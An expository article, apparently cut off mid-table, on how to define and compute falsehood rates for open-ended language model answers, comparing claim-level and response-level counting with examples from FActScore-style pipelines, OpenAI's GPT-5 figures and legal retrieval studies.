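# What a falsehood rate for open-ended language model answers should count

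## What a falsehood rate has to specify

A falsehood rate measures how often a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives false information. The rate is easy to interpret on a multiple-choice test, because each question has one right answer and the model either picks it or doesn't. Open-ended answers are harder to score because they run to several sentences and mix true statements with false ones, so anyone reporting a rate must first decide what to count.

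Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a model replies: "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and studied in Paris. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in 1936." Only the year of death is wrong; she died in 1934. A checker can split the response into claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be true or false. One checker finds five claims: that she grew up in Warsaw, studied in Paris, won each of the two prizes, and died in 1936. One of the five is false, so the error rate is 20%. If the checker counts responses instead of claims, the error rate is 100%, because the only response contains an error. A second checker, who separates each prize from its year, finds seven claims and reports 14%. All three rates are calculated correctly, so a buyer who reads on a certificate that the model "states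 falsehoods less than 1% of the time" can't tell which calculation the certifier used.

The gap is just as wide in real systems. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems that look up legal texts and then write an answer from them. On 149 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the best system paired BM25 keyword search with GPT-5. Its claim-level error rate was 1.5%, yet 20.1% of its answers contained at least one error. Its answers averaged about 18 claims, so each answer had many chances to include an error. The choice of rate can also change which system looks better. With the same search method, GPT-4 had a lower claim-level error rate than the open-weight model Mixtral (2.9% against 3.4%), but more of its answers contained an error (30.9% against 20.1%).

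### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Statisticians have separate words for three things that "error rate" can mean. The estimand is the exact quantity an audit sets out to measure, which the auditor fixes before choosing any data or method. The estimator is the procedure that turns data into a figure, and the estimate is that figure. An auditor might want to know what share of a model's responses to patients' questions contain a false claim (the estimand), might have doctors check 500 responses and divide the number that contain a false claim by 500 (the estimator), and might get 4.2% (the estimate). More data will make a rough estimate more precise, but it won't help if the auditor measured the wrong quantity.

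The practice of first defining the estimand comes from drug trials. *Choosing Estimands in Clinical Trials* (2019) traces the discussion to an expert panel of the US National Research Council that was worried about missing data. The standard text is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. The US regulator, the FDA, issued it as guidance in *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials* (2021).

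In a drug trial, some patients stop taking the drug, some add a second one, and some die. "The effect of the drug" could therefore mean the effect on everyone who started it or on those who could keep taking it. Both questions are sensible, and they can have different answers. So ICH requires a trial's planners to specify the treatment and what they compare it with, the population of patients, the variable they will record for each patient, and the summary across the population. They must also say how each of these deals with "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or whether it exists. The trial's objective should determine the estimand, and the estimand should determine the method. ICH warns against letting the available data and a familiar analysis determine the estimand instead.

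Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted this scheme to AI. Their version specifies the scope, the way evaluators obtain and handle data, the metric, and the aggregation. One of their own projects shows why data handling belongs in the definition. They had evaluated a system that groups patent records by inventor, and to save labour the annotators started from the system's own output and corrected it. They later argued that the resulting score measured the system against a version of its own output with the sufficiently obvious errors fixed, rather than against the truth. That is a legitimate estimand, and they think they should have declared it as such instead of listing it as a caveat. Similarly, a fact-checker who reads a fluent answer and marks whatever looks wrong counts only the errors that are obvious enough to notice.

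### The choices

For a falsehood rate, the scheme comes down to six decisions.

1. The unit. An auditor can count claims, responses, sessions (continuous conversations of one or more responses) or users. The name on a published figure may not settle which. In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), "hallucination rate" means the percentage of outputs that contain a hallucination, while Das and colleagues use the phrase for claims and for answers. Anyone who counts claims also needs a rule for splitting responses, as the Curie example shows.

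2. The statements that count. Responses contain advice, opinions, pleasantries and claims that nobody can check. For *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), researchers split model outputs into 85,022 claims and found 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. Keep the unverifiable claims in the denominator and the rate is 6.5%. Drop them and it is 6.7%. Treat them as errors and it is 9.1%.

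3. What makes a statement false. The auditor needs a reference standard, the source or procedure whose verdict will stand as the truth, and a rule for claims on which the source is silent. In their main figures Das and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or merely fails to support it; they also define a strict rate for contradicted claims alone.

4. The weight of an error. A wrong middle initial and a wrong drug dose each count as one error unless the auditor decides otherwise.

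5. Abstentions, meaning responses in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. They resemble the intercurrent events of drug trials, and in particular the ones that leave nothing to measure. One of ICH's strategies folds the event into the outcome: a patient who quits because of side effects counts as a treatment failure, and by analogy a refusal would count as a failed response. Another restricts the question to patients who would tolerate the drug, or here to prompts the model would answer. ICH cautions that the people who stay on one drug are often not comparable with the people who stay on another. Comparing model A on the questions A answered with model B on the questions B answered invites the same error. AI auditors do have one advantage over trial statisticians, since they can put the same question to both models and see which ones both answer.

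6. The summary. The auditor may pool all claims, average over responses, or report how bad the worst response was.

### One notation for all of them

Let $x$ be a prompt from the population the audit concerns, $y$ the model's response, and $C(y)$ the set of claims in that response. Each claim $c$ gets three numbers. The inclusion indicator $a(c)$ is 1 if the claim counts and 0 if the auditor leaves it out. The falsehood indicator $f(c)$ is 1 if the reference standard makes the claim false and 0 otherwise. The weight $w(c)$ is zero or more, and equals 1 for every claim when all errors count alike. Each response then has a total of counted claims and a total of counted falsehoods:

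$$N(y)=\sum_{c\in C(y)} a(c)\,w(c), \qquad F(y)=\sum_{c\in C(y)} a(c)\,f(c)\,w(c).$$

Three basic rates follow, with E for the average over the population of prompts and P for probability:

$$R_{\text{claim}}=\frac{\operatorname{E}(F)}{\operatorname{E}(N)}, \qquad R_{\text{share}}=\operatorname{E}\!\left(\frac{F}{N}\right), \qquad R_{\text{response}}=\operatorname{P}(F>0).$$

$R_{\text{claim}}$ is the total number of false claims divided by the total number of claims. $R_{\text{share}}$ is the average, across responses, of the share of each response's claims that are false. $R_{\text{response}}$ is the probability that a response contains at least one false claim that counts. Suppose one response makes 2 claims, 1 of them false, and another makes 18 claims, all true. Then $R_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 in 20, or 5%, $R_{\text{share}}$ is the average of 50% and 0%, or 25%, and $R_{\text{response}}$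 is 50%.

The first two forms differ because the ratio of totals gives every claim an equal vote, so that long responses dominate, while the average share gives every response an equal vote. Provided every response has something to count, the difference is exactly

$$R_{\text{claim}}-R_{\text{share}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N,\,F/N)}{\operatorname{E}(N)},$$

where Cov is the covariance. If a model's longer answers have a higher share of errors, the ratio of totals comes out above the average share; if its shorter answers do, below. The average share can never exceed the response-level rate, since the false share within a response is at most 1 and is 0 when the response has no error. The ratio of totals has no such ceiling: one very long response full of errors can push it above the response-level rate.

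Whether a rate pools all claims or averages each answer's share can change which model ranks better, as the legal data show. Das and colleagues define their claim-level rate as a proportion of all generated claims, which reads like a ratio of totals, but they print it as a mean with a standard deviation, which looks like an average of shares. Their counts of errors per answer allow a rough check. GPT-4 made 63 hallucinated claims in its 149 answers and Mixtral made 43. At their average lengths of 13.5 and 10.1 claims, that is about 3.1% of all claims for GPT-4 and 2.9% for Mixtral. The published figures were 2.9% for GPT-4 and 3.4% for Mixtral, which reverses the order even though the answers and the verdicts on every claim are the same.

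A response with nothing to count, such as a plain refusal, has $N=0$. It doesn't affect the ratio of totals, but it leaves the average share undefined unless the auditor adopts a rule for such responses, and it lowers the response-level rate unless the auditor excludes it. The same formulas apply to sessions or users if $y$ stands for everything the model wrote in the session or to the user. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating interactive systems, shows how the testing method can determine the unit by default. The unit is a prompt in an offline benchmark, a simulated conversation in a user simulation, and a user in a live experiment.

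A falsehood rate also has to specify the population that $x$ is drawn from. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A single accuracy figure may refer to either. The mix of questions can determine which model ranks higher. In a test of formatting instructions described by Binette and Reiter, Llama 2 7b beat an early Mistral model on easy questions (88% success against 80%) but lost on hard ones (36% against 45%).

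### Why a certificate needs more precision than a benchmark

The question of which unit to use dates back to at least 2021, when *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems and discussed how to measure a whole system against them. It suggested averaging over some distribution of inputs and noted that evaluators could count negligent falsehoods (roughly, those an AI system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false) per claim, per word, per question answered or per conversation. The Curie response scores 1 in 5 per claim, 1 in 31 per word and 1 per question. Counting per question or per conversation gives an average number of falsehoods, E(F) in the notation above, which can exceed 1, unlike the share of conversations with at least one falsehood. The paper did not choose among the four units but suggested that combining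 several metrics might help.

In their proposal, evaluation serves two purposes in governance, adjudication and certification. Adjudication happens after deployment, when someone reports a statement and a body rules on whether it broke the standard. Certification happens before deployment and concerns the system as a whole. A certifier who wants to publish a rate needs a standard of truth, a denominator, a weighting across answers and a population of prompts; of these, an adjudicator ruling on a single statement needs only the first.

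Researchers can often use a looser definition, because they mostly compare models under a common rule. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how well language models can name who wrote an academic paper, computed three different hallucination rates. The rates were almost perfectly correlated (r above 0.98) and put academic fields in the same order. The choice of formula also made no difference to the study's question, whether models do better on highly cited papers. But the levels can still differ. One of the formulas returns zero whenever a model only invents authors or only omits them, however many it gets wrong, while the other two count those errors. A certificate with a 1% threshold depends on the level, so agreement about rankings is not enough to justify a looser definition there.

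The larger reason is that a developer who needs the certificate will optimise whatever the certifier measures, and any choice the certifier leaves open will tend to go the developer's way. Evans and colleagues warned that dividing by the number of claims rewards developers for padding answers with obvious truths. In July 2026 the US standards institute launched a testing programme with datasets that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, so that test items do not leak into training data. Hiding the questions does not prevent padding, however, because a developer who knows the formula can pad answers without having seen them. The formula can hardly stay secret, since buyers need it to understand the certificate.

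Drug regulators face sponsors with similar motives. ICH asks sponsors to state the primary estimand in the trial protocol and to describe the method of analysis in enough detail that a third party could replicate it precisely. It also warns that changing the estimand during a trial can damage the trial's credibility. A certifier who decides how to treat refusals or unverifiable claims after seeing a model's answers risks the same loss of credibility.

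## The case for counting false claims

The case for counting claims starts with the fact that long answers are seldom wholly true or wholly false. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies written by ChatGPT and found that 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. An average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and an average biography about 35. A single verdict on the whole biography discards nearly all of that detail. The paper gives the example of two biographies, one with two-thirds of its claims supported and the other with a tenth. A rule that accepts only entirely correct answers scores both at zero, although a reader would be far better off with the first.

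An auditor could keep the sentence as the unit and add a "partly supported" label. Min and colleagues object that such a label can be subjective, so annotators may often disagree. They have less room to disagree about a claim that contains one piece of information, because they can look it up and answer yes or no.

Counting claims also shows where the errors are. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that splitting a statement lets a checker find evidence for each part separately and see which part departs from the source. In the ChatGPT biographies, the share of supported claims fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, a pattern that a single verdict on each biography could not reveal.

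The claim-level rate also reflects improvements that a response-level rate does not. If a developer cuts the false claims in every answer from five to one, at the same length, the product is much better. The claim-level rate falls by four-fifths, but the response-level rate stays at 100%. The claim-level rate also suits people who use only part of a long answer. Someone who takes one date from a page of history wants to know how likely that date is to be wrong.

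### How FActScore works

The FActScore metric made this approach standard. Min and colleagues sampled 183 people who had Wikipedia pages and asked three commercial systems for a biography of each: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. After they set refusals aside, InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. The work cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

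The score for one answer is the share of its claims that the source supports, and the score for a system is the average over the answers it gives. If $s(c)$ is 1 when the source supports claim $c$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{FActScore}=\operatorname{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{|C(y)|}\sum_{c\in C(y)}s(c)\;\Big|\;\text{the model answers }x\right].$$

In the previous section's notation, this is $1 - R_{\text{share}}$ for an auditor who counts every claim equally, treats unsupported claims as false and considers only prompts the model answers.

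The definition rests on three stated assumptions: that whether the source supports a claim is not open to reasonable dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because that pairing roughly satisfies the first and third. They say the metric does not suit debatable topics or sources that often conflict.

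Even for biographies, "unsupported" corresponds only loosely to "false". In a close examination of 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, a single sentence of Wikipedia contradicted only 13. The evidence against another 7 came from reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it would have mentioned if true. Five claims were subjective, one was irrelevant, one involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia, and three were annotators' mistakes. Reporting all 30 as false would therefore overstate the number of falsehoods. By contrast, inspecting the source can't confirm the equal-weight assumption, which is a decision about what the rate should measure.

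Irrelevant claims bring in another decision, one that the formula doesn't show. The published figures work out only if these claims stay in the denominator and count as unsupported. That hardly matters for ChatGPT, whose score would rise from 58.3% to roughly 65% without them. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and its score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%. Its error rate would therefore halve if the auditor dropped claims that are off the subject. (The scores themselves, including InstructGPT's 42.5%, are history: all three systems date from 2023 or earlier.)

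Min and colleagues acknowledge the metric's main gap, which is that it measures precision (how much of what the model wrote is supported) but not recall (how much of what it should have written is there). In one of their examples, a biography of Mary I of England has high precision even though it explains how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it and became queen. A model can also raise its score by refusing often or writing less, so they recommend publishing the score with the refusal rate and the average number of claims. In their comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 refused less often and made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37.

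They also built an automatic version to avoid paying annotators. InstructGPT splits the answer into claims, a retrieval program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model decides whether each claim is true given those passages. With the best set-up for each system, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. That accuracy applies to the total score, not to the judgments of individual claims. ChatGPT made fewer mistakes on individual claims than a combination built on the open-weight model LLaMA, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so its totals were often too high. The LLaMA combination's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

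### What later pipelines changed

A claim taken out of context may be impossible to check. For example, no one can check "She died in 1936" without knowing who "she" is. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes this rewriting as focused on pronouns and phrases such as "the university". SAFE then excludes claims that are irrelevant to the prompt, which deals with the problem that PerplexityAI's biographies raised. It checks the rest with Google Search, so it can handle subjects that Wikipedia covers badly.

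Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, built a similar evaluator. A language model turns the rewritten claim into a search query, reads the results, and can write one more query based on them before it gives a verdict. To save money, they searched Wikipedia instead of Google, and concluded that this had very little effect. Their counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but their counts of unsupported claims, which a falsehood rate depends on, correlated at only 0.82. Both evaluators also combine precision with a target number of claims, so that a very short answer can't get a high score on precision alone.

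All these steps take time. VeriScore, a 2024 pipeline that counts only verifiable claims, makes one model call per sentence to extract claims, then one web search and one model call to check each claim. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *VERIFASTSCORE* that an average response had 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore needed 60 calls and about 100 seconds to score it. Their replacement, VeriFastScore, searches once per sentence and gives the whole response and all the evidence to one small model, which they trained to list the claims and verdicts together. Searching cost about 1 cent per response, down from 1.7 cents, excluding any charge for running the models. They report a 6.6-fold speed-up overall, although their average times (104 seconds against 23) imply about 4.5. They may have averaged the speed-ups of individual responses instead of dividing the average times.

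The faster pipeline does not always count the same claims as VeriScore. It found the same claim and gave the same verdict 66% of the time, gave a different verdict 18%, and missed the claim 15%. The first author checked 401 of its claims by hand, and all of them came from the responses. But it had left claims out of 29% of the responses, and in half of those it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. If later claims are less accurate, as they were in the 2023 biographies, a pipeline that skips the beginning of an answer will tend to overstate the falsehood rate.

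### How many claims an answer contains

A claim-level rate divides by the total number of claims, which depends on the decomposer, the person or program that splits the answer into claims. Liu and colleagues cite the example of a text that places France in Europe and gives its 2026 population, excluding the overseas departments, as 64.5 million. RefChecker, which extracts triples of subject, relation and object, splits this text into four claims. VeriScore keeps qualifying details attached and produces two. If only the year is wrong, the error rate is 25% by the first count and 50% by the second.

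Both ways of splitting are reasonable. Small claims isolate the error but can leave out context, and a checker can't tell whether 64.5 million is right without knowing the year and the territory. Large claims keep that context, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim false. Liu and colleagues' method, TriQua, keeps the details attached to the claim for checking but scores them separately. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores were closer to human scores than those from scoring each claim as a whole, though they still differed from the human score for a biography by about 8 percentage points on average.

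The choice of method can double the denominator. The three methods found similar numbers of claims in the biographies, between 3,253 and 3,567. But on 200 GPT-4 answers about more abstract subjects, such as psychology and virology, RefChecker found 5,198 claims, TriQua 10,032 and VeriScore 10,686. TriQua's count rises to 15,216 if each qualifying detail counts as well. Claims per answer therefore range from 26 to 76. If every answer contained exactly one error, and every method counted it as one false claim, the falsehood rate would be 3.8% with RefChecker and 1.3% with TriQua's higher count.

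Wanner and colleagues measured how much scores change in practice when only the decomposer changes. They compared six decomposers, using the same grader and the same 6,000 biographies written by 12 language models. Four of the decomposers prompt a language model with instructions and worked examples. One of these, their own, uses examples based on Bertrand Russell's theory that complex statements reduce to simple facts about individuals and their relations. The fifth adds a grammatical analysis to the prompt. The sixth, PredPatt, extracts claims from each sentence's grammatical structure and uses a language model only to make them readable.

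| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Average share supported |
|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| Russell-based prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |

PredPatt is the outlier, mostly because it works badly. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil", and only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentence. Among the other methods, the average score varied by 2.3 points, and the finest splitting gave the same average as the coarsest. Scores for individual models varied more. GPT-4 fell from 54.8% with the WiCE prompt to 51.1% with the Russell-based one, while Dolly, a much weaker model, rose from 13.9% to 16.5%. InstructGPT was slightly ahead of Alpaca 65B with the WiCE prompt but four points behind with the Russell-based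 one.

This stability may not hold for more accurate systems. About two-thirds of the claims in those biographies were unsupported, so finer splitting increased the number of false claims as well as true ones. When an answer's only error is a date, finer splitting adds true claims but still leaves one false claim. This is how the second checker in the Marie Curie example lowered the rate from 20% to 14%. A certificate with a 1% limit concerns answers like this one, which contain few errors.

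The grader may matter more than the decomposer. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compared three set-ups on biographies by ten older models. With InstructGPT splitting the text, GPT-4 scored 73.1% with one grader and 59.9% with another. It scored 50.1% when the decomposer and grader were both different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that further drop came from the splitting. This third set-up's scores correlated with those of each older one at over 0.99, yet GPT-4's rate of unsupported claims rose from 27% to 50% across the three.

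Decomposers can also add claims that the answer never made, which are then counted against the model in the falsehood rate. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any claim that doesn't follow from the original sentence. Newer decomposers seldom need much deletion. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the response and 13 that made sense only in context. Results are worse on abstract subjects. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, 1.5% to 9% of claims from the abstract GPT-4 answers did not follow from the text, depending on the method and the judging model. Even the low end of that range exceeds a 1% limit.

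Even with a faithful decomposer, researchers disagree about how small a claim should be. None of the methods that Wanner and colleagues tried separated the day, month and year in a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, although a model could get any one of them wrong. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared machine-made claims with human-written ones for 635 sentences. The best method, which used Gemini-3-Pro, scored 81.8 out of 100 on a measure of shared words, which penalises different phrasing as well as different splits. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues (2025), who trained a decomposer to make the grader as confident as possible and found that the best claim size depends on the grader. Sometimes it is better not to split at all. When Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with their evidence, a strong model did better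 overall by judging each claim whole than by judging its parts.

The definition of the rate should therefore include the decomposer. An auditor needs to name the model and version that splits the answers and publish the full prompt, including the worked examples, which seemed to Wanner and colleagues to influence the splits more than the instructions did.

### Pooling claims or averaging answers

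The earlier example had two answers, one with 2 claims (1 false) and one with 18 (none false). Pooling the claims gave an error rate of 5%, and averaging the two answers' error rates gave 25%. Pooling estimates the chance that a claim drawn at random from everything the model wrote is false, while averaging estimates that chance when an answer is picked at random first and then a claim is picked at random from it.

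FActScore averages the scores of individual answers, which fits poorly with its assumption that all claims matter equally. Claims have equal weight within an answer, but not across answers with different numbers of claims. In the example, each claim in the short answer carries a quarter of the total weight and each claim in the long one carries one thirty-sixth, so a claim in the short answer counts nine times as much. Averaging is easy to confuse with pooling all the claims. Lage and Ostermann describe FActScore as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, which is the pooled version.

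The biographies that Wanner and colleagues used show how large the effect can be. Their data still included refusals, which the decomposers split into claims like any other text. When the researchers deleted claims that did not follow from the original sentences, the average number per ChatGPT biography under the WiCE prompt fell only from 20.4 to 20.2. A pooled score would have risen by less than one point, but the published score, which averages over answers, rose from 51.4% to 60.2%. Refusals probably explain the jump. ChatGPT refused about 16% of these prompts, and a refusal that yields one or two unsupported claims scores zero and counts as much as a full biography until those claims are deleted and it has nothing left to score.

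Pooling protects the rate from such accidents. But a model that writes accurate essays and careless one-line replies can have a low pooled rate even if most of its users ask for one-line replies. Averaging gives each of those replies as much weight as an essay, but very short answers make the rate swing, since an answer with a single claim can only score 0% or 100%. Pooling is the more natural choice for a certificate about what the model writes, and averaging is more natural for one about the answers people receive. Both rates use the same verdicts, so a certifier can publish both without checking more claims.

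## The case for counting responses that contain an error

People receive whole answers and usually act on them whole. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a small child, and the response contains 19 true statements about the drug and one wrong dose. The claim-level rate is 5%, but a parent who follows the response still gives the wrong dose. Lawyers face the same problem. Das and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a court imposed sanctions over a legal filing that cited court decisions an AI system had invented. Accurate citations elsewhere in the filing would not have helped.

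Some errors also undermine every statement that depends on them. One test question in the same study asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement. A model that accepts the premise can still send the reader looking for a nonexistent registry, even if it also makes a dozen accurate statements about data protection.

The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain an error. Subtracting it from 100% gives the chance that a user can rely on an answer without correcting it. It is also the more natural reading of a certificate that says a model "states falsehoods less than 1% of the time", since "of the time" suggests occasions on which someone asks a question.

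Counting responses also has a technical advantage, because the result depends much less on how the checker splits the text. The two checkers who disagreed about the claim-level rate of the Marie Curie response would both record one response with an error. The number of true claims around the wrong date doesn't matter, as long as the checker notices the error.

### From one rate to the other

Suppose every response contains $n$ claims, each claim has the same probability $p$ of being false, and the errors are independent, so that one false claim makes another no more likely. Any one claim is true with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ are true with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one false claim is therefore

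$$R_{\text{response}}=1-(1-p)^n.$$

A 1% limit is far stricter when applied to responses than to claims. If 1% of claims are false, about 5% of five-claim responses contain an error, as do 18% of twenty-claim responses and 63% of hundred-claim responses. To get the share of twenty-claim responses with an error below 1%, a developer would need a claim-level rate of about 0.05%, or one false claim in 2,000.

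The same arithmetic applies to a checker's mistakes. A checker who wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred will find an "error" in 18% of twenty-claim responses that contain no errors. Splitting responses into smaller claims can therefore still raise the measured response-level rate, because it gives the checker more chances to be wrong.

Real errors are seldom independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong, and a model makes more mistakes when asked about an obscure subject than a famous one. Both effects cluster the errors in fewer responses. Suppose 100 responses contain 10 claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 5% however the errors are distributed. If no response has more than one error, 50% of responses contain an error. If the errors are independent, about 40% do. If all the errors are in five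 responses, 5% do. For responses of $n$ claims each and a claim-level rate of $p$, the response-level rate can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger).

Uneven length has a similar effect. If half the responses had 1 claim and half had 19, the average would still be 10, but independent errors in 5% of claims would affect only 34% of responses, compared with 40% if every response had 10 claims.

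One relationship holds without any assumption about independence or length. In the notation used earlier, where $F$ is the number of false claims in a response and $N$ the number of claims,

$$R_{\text{response}}=\frac{\operatorname{E}(F)}{\operatorname{E}(F\mid F>0)}=\frac{R_{\text{claim}}\operatorname{E}(N)}{\operatorname{E}(F\mid F>0)}.$$

The share of responses that contain an error equals the average number of false claims per response divided by the average number in responses that have at least one. An auditor can calculate the first average from the pooled claim-level rate and the average number of claims per response, but still needs to know the second.

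### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gave both rates for the same responses. OpenAI tested the fast gpt-5-main and the slower gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, along with their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3. The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. Another model, also with web access, looked for factual errors and classified them as major or minor.

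The first three columns below are from OpenAI. The last is calculated with the formula above, after adding the incorrect claims back in to get the total number of claims per response.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any incorrect claim, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
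| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

gpt-5-thinking averages 7.2 correct claims per response and has an error rate of 4.5%, so it makes about 7.5 claims per response in total. If errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one. OpenAI's figure for the share of responses with an error is 4.8%, about a sixth of that.

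The gap could arise because errors cluster in the same responses, or because the two rates count different errors. OpenAI's claim-level rate counts both minor and major errors, but its response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error. A response whose only error is a slightly wrong date therefore raises only the claim-level rate.

These figures don't rule out either explanation. The average gpt-5-thinking response contained about 0.34 incorrect claims. If clustering were the whole explanation, the 4.8% of responses with a major error would have to contain all the incorrect claims, or about seven each. Since the average response had only 7.5 claims, those responses would have to be almost entirely false or much longer than average. If the restriction to major errors were the whole explanation, and errors were independent, about one error in seven would be major. That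 is easier to believe, and some clustering is likely as well, but the mixture is unknown. Knowing the share of responses with any error, or the share of claims with a major one, would help a great deal in estimating it.

The choice of rate also changes how large an improvement looks. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower claim-level error rate than o3 but 78% fewer responses with a major error. The two rates were 26% and 44% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. The choice even changes the order of the two older models, since o3 had a slightly lower claim-level rate than GPT-4o but slightly more responses with a major error.

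OpenAI published only claim-level rates for a second group of tests, which used prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers. It reported a rate of about 1% or less for gpt-5-thinking with browsing, compared with 4.5% on the ChatGPT prompts. Even at a 1% rate, many detailed answers could contain an error because each makes many claims. If errors were independent, about a third of 40-claim answers would contain at least one.

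### How far errors cluster in legal answers

For each of their eight legal systems, Das and colleagues published how many answers had no hallucinated claims, how many had one, and so on. OpenAI left this breakdown out. Across both of their legal sources, about 61% of the answers with an error had exactly one, and the most in any answer was nine.

The best system tested on the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25, made 51 hallucinated claims in 149 answers. Its average of 0.34 per answer happens to be the same as gpt-5-thinking's in OpenAI's test. If the errors had been independent, about 29% of answers would have contained at least one, but the 51 claims fell in only 30 answers, or 20.1%. If gpt-5-thinking's errors clustered to the same degree, about a fifth of its responses would contain an error, and about a quarter of those would contain a major one. This is only an illustration, because the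 legal answers were longer and the checkers compared them with different evidence.

Errors also clustered more in some legal question-answering systems than in others. Two of the systems used E5, a search program that matches texts by meaning. If errors in different claims were independent, 20.2% of the GDPR answers from GPT-4 with E5 would contain an error, and 20.1% did. For GPT-5 with E5, the expected share would be 49%, but the actual share was 36.2%. No fixed conversion from the error rate per claim to the error rate per response would have worked for both systems.

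The table gives all four rates for the GDPR questions. The "strict" rates leave out claims that are merely unsupported.

| System (GDPR) | Claims per answer | Claim-level | Strict claim-level | Answer-level | Strict answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 29.5% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 30.9% | 14.7% |
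| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 20.1% | 10.7% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 3.4% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 20.1% | 11.4% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 1.5% | 36.2% | 5.3% |

GPT-4 with BM25 ranks second best of eight systems by the share of claims that are hallucinated, but sixth by the share of answers that contain a hallucinated claim. Its answers were long and had few errors each, but many of them contained at least one. GPT-5 with E5 ranks seventh on both measures but has the lowest strict answer-level rate. Most of its hallucinated claims were additions that the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted, so its rank depends on whether those additions count as errors.

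The response-level rate leaves out how much information an answer gives. Three systems tie for first place, each with an error in 20.1% of answers. One of them, GPT-5 with BM25, made 17.9 claims per answer, while another, GPT-4 with E5, made 6.9, so a user of the first got about two and a half times as much information at the same risk of an error. Someone who wanted a complete account of a legal duty would prefer the first. A developer can also lower the response-level rate by making answers shorter, so it should be reported with the average number of correct claims, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

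The second test used 168 questions in French about a national civil code.

| System (civil code) | Claims per answer | Claim-level | Strict claim-level | Answer-level | Strict answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 6.1 | 17.9% | 5.0% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 6.4 | 16.4% | 6.6% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
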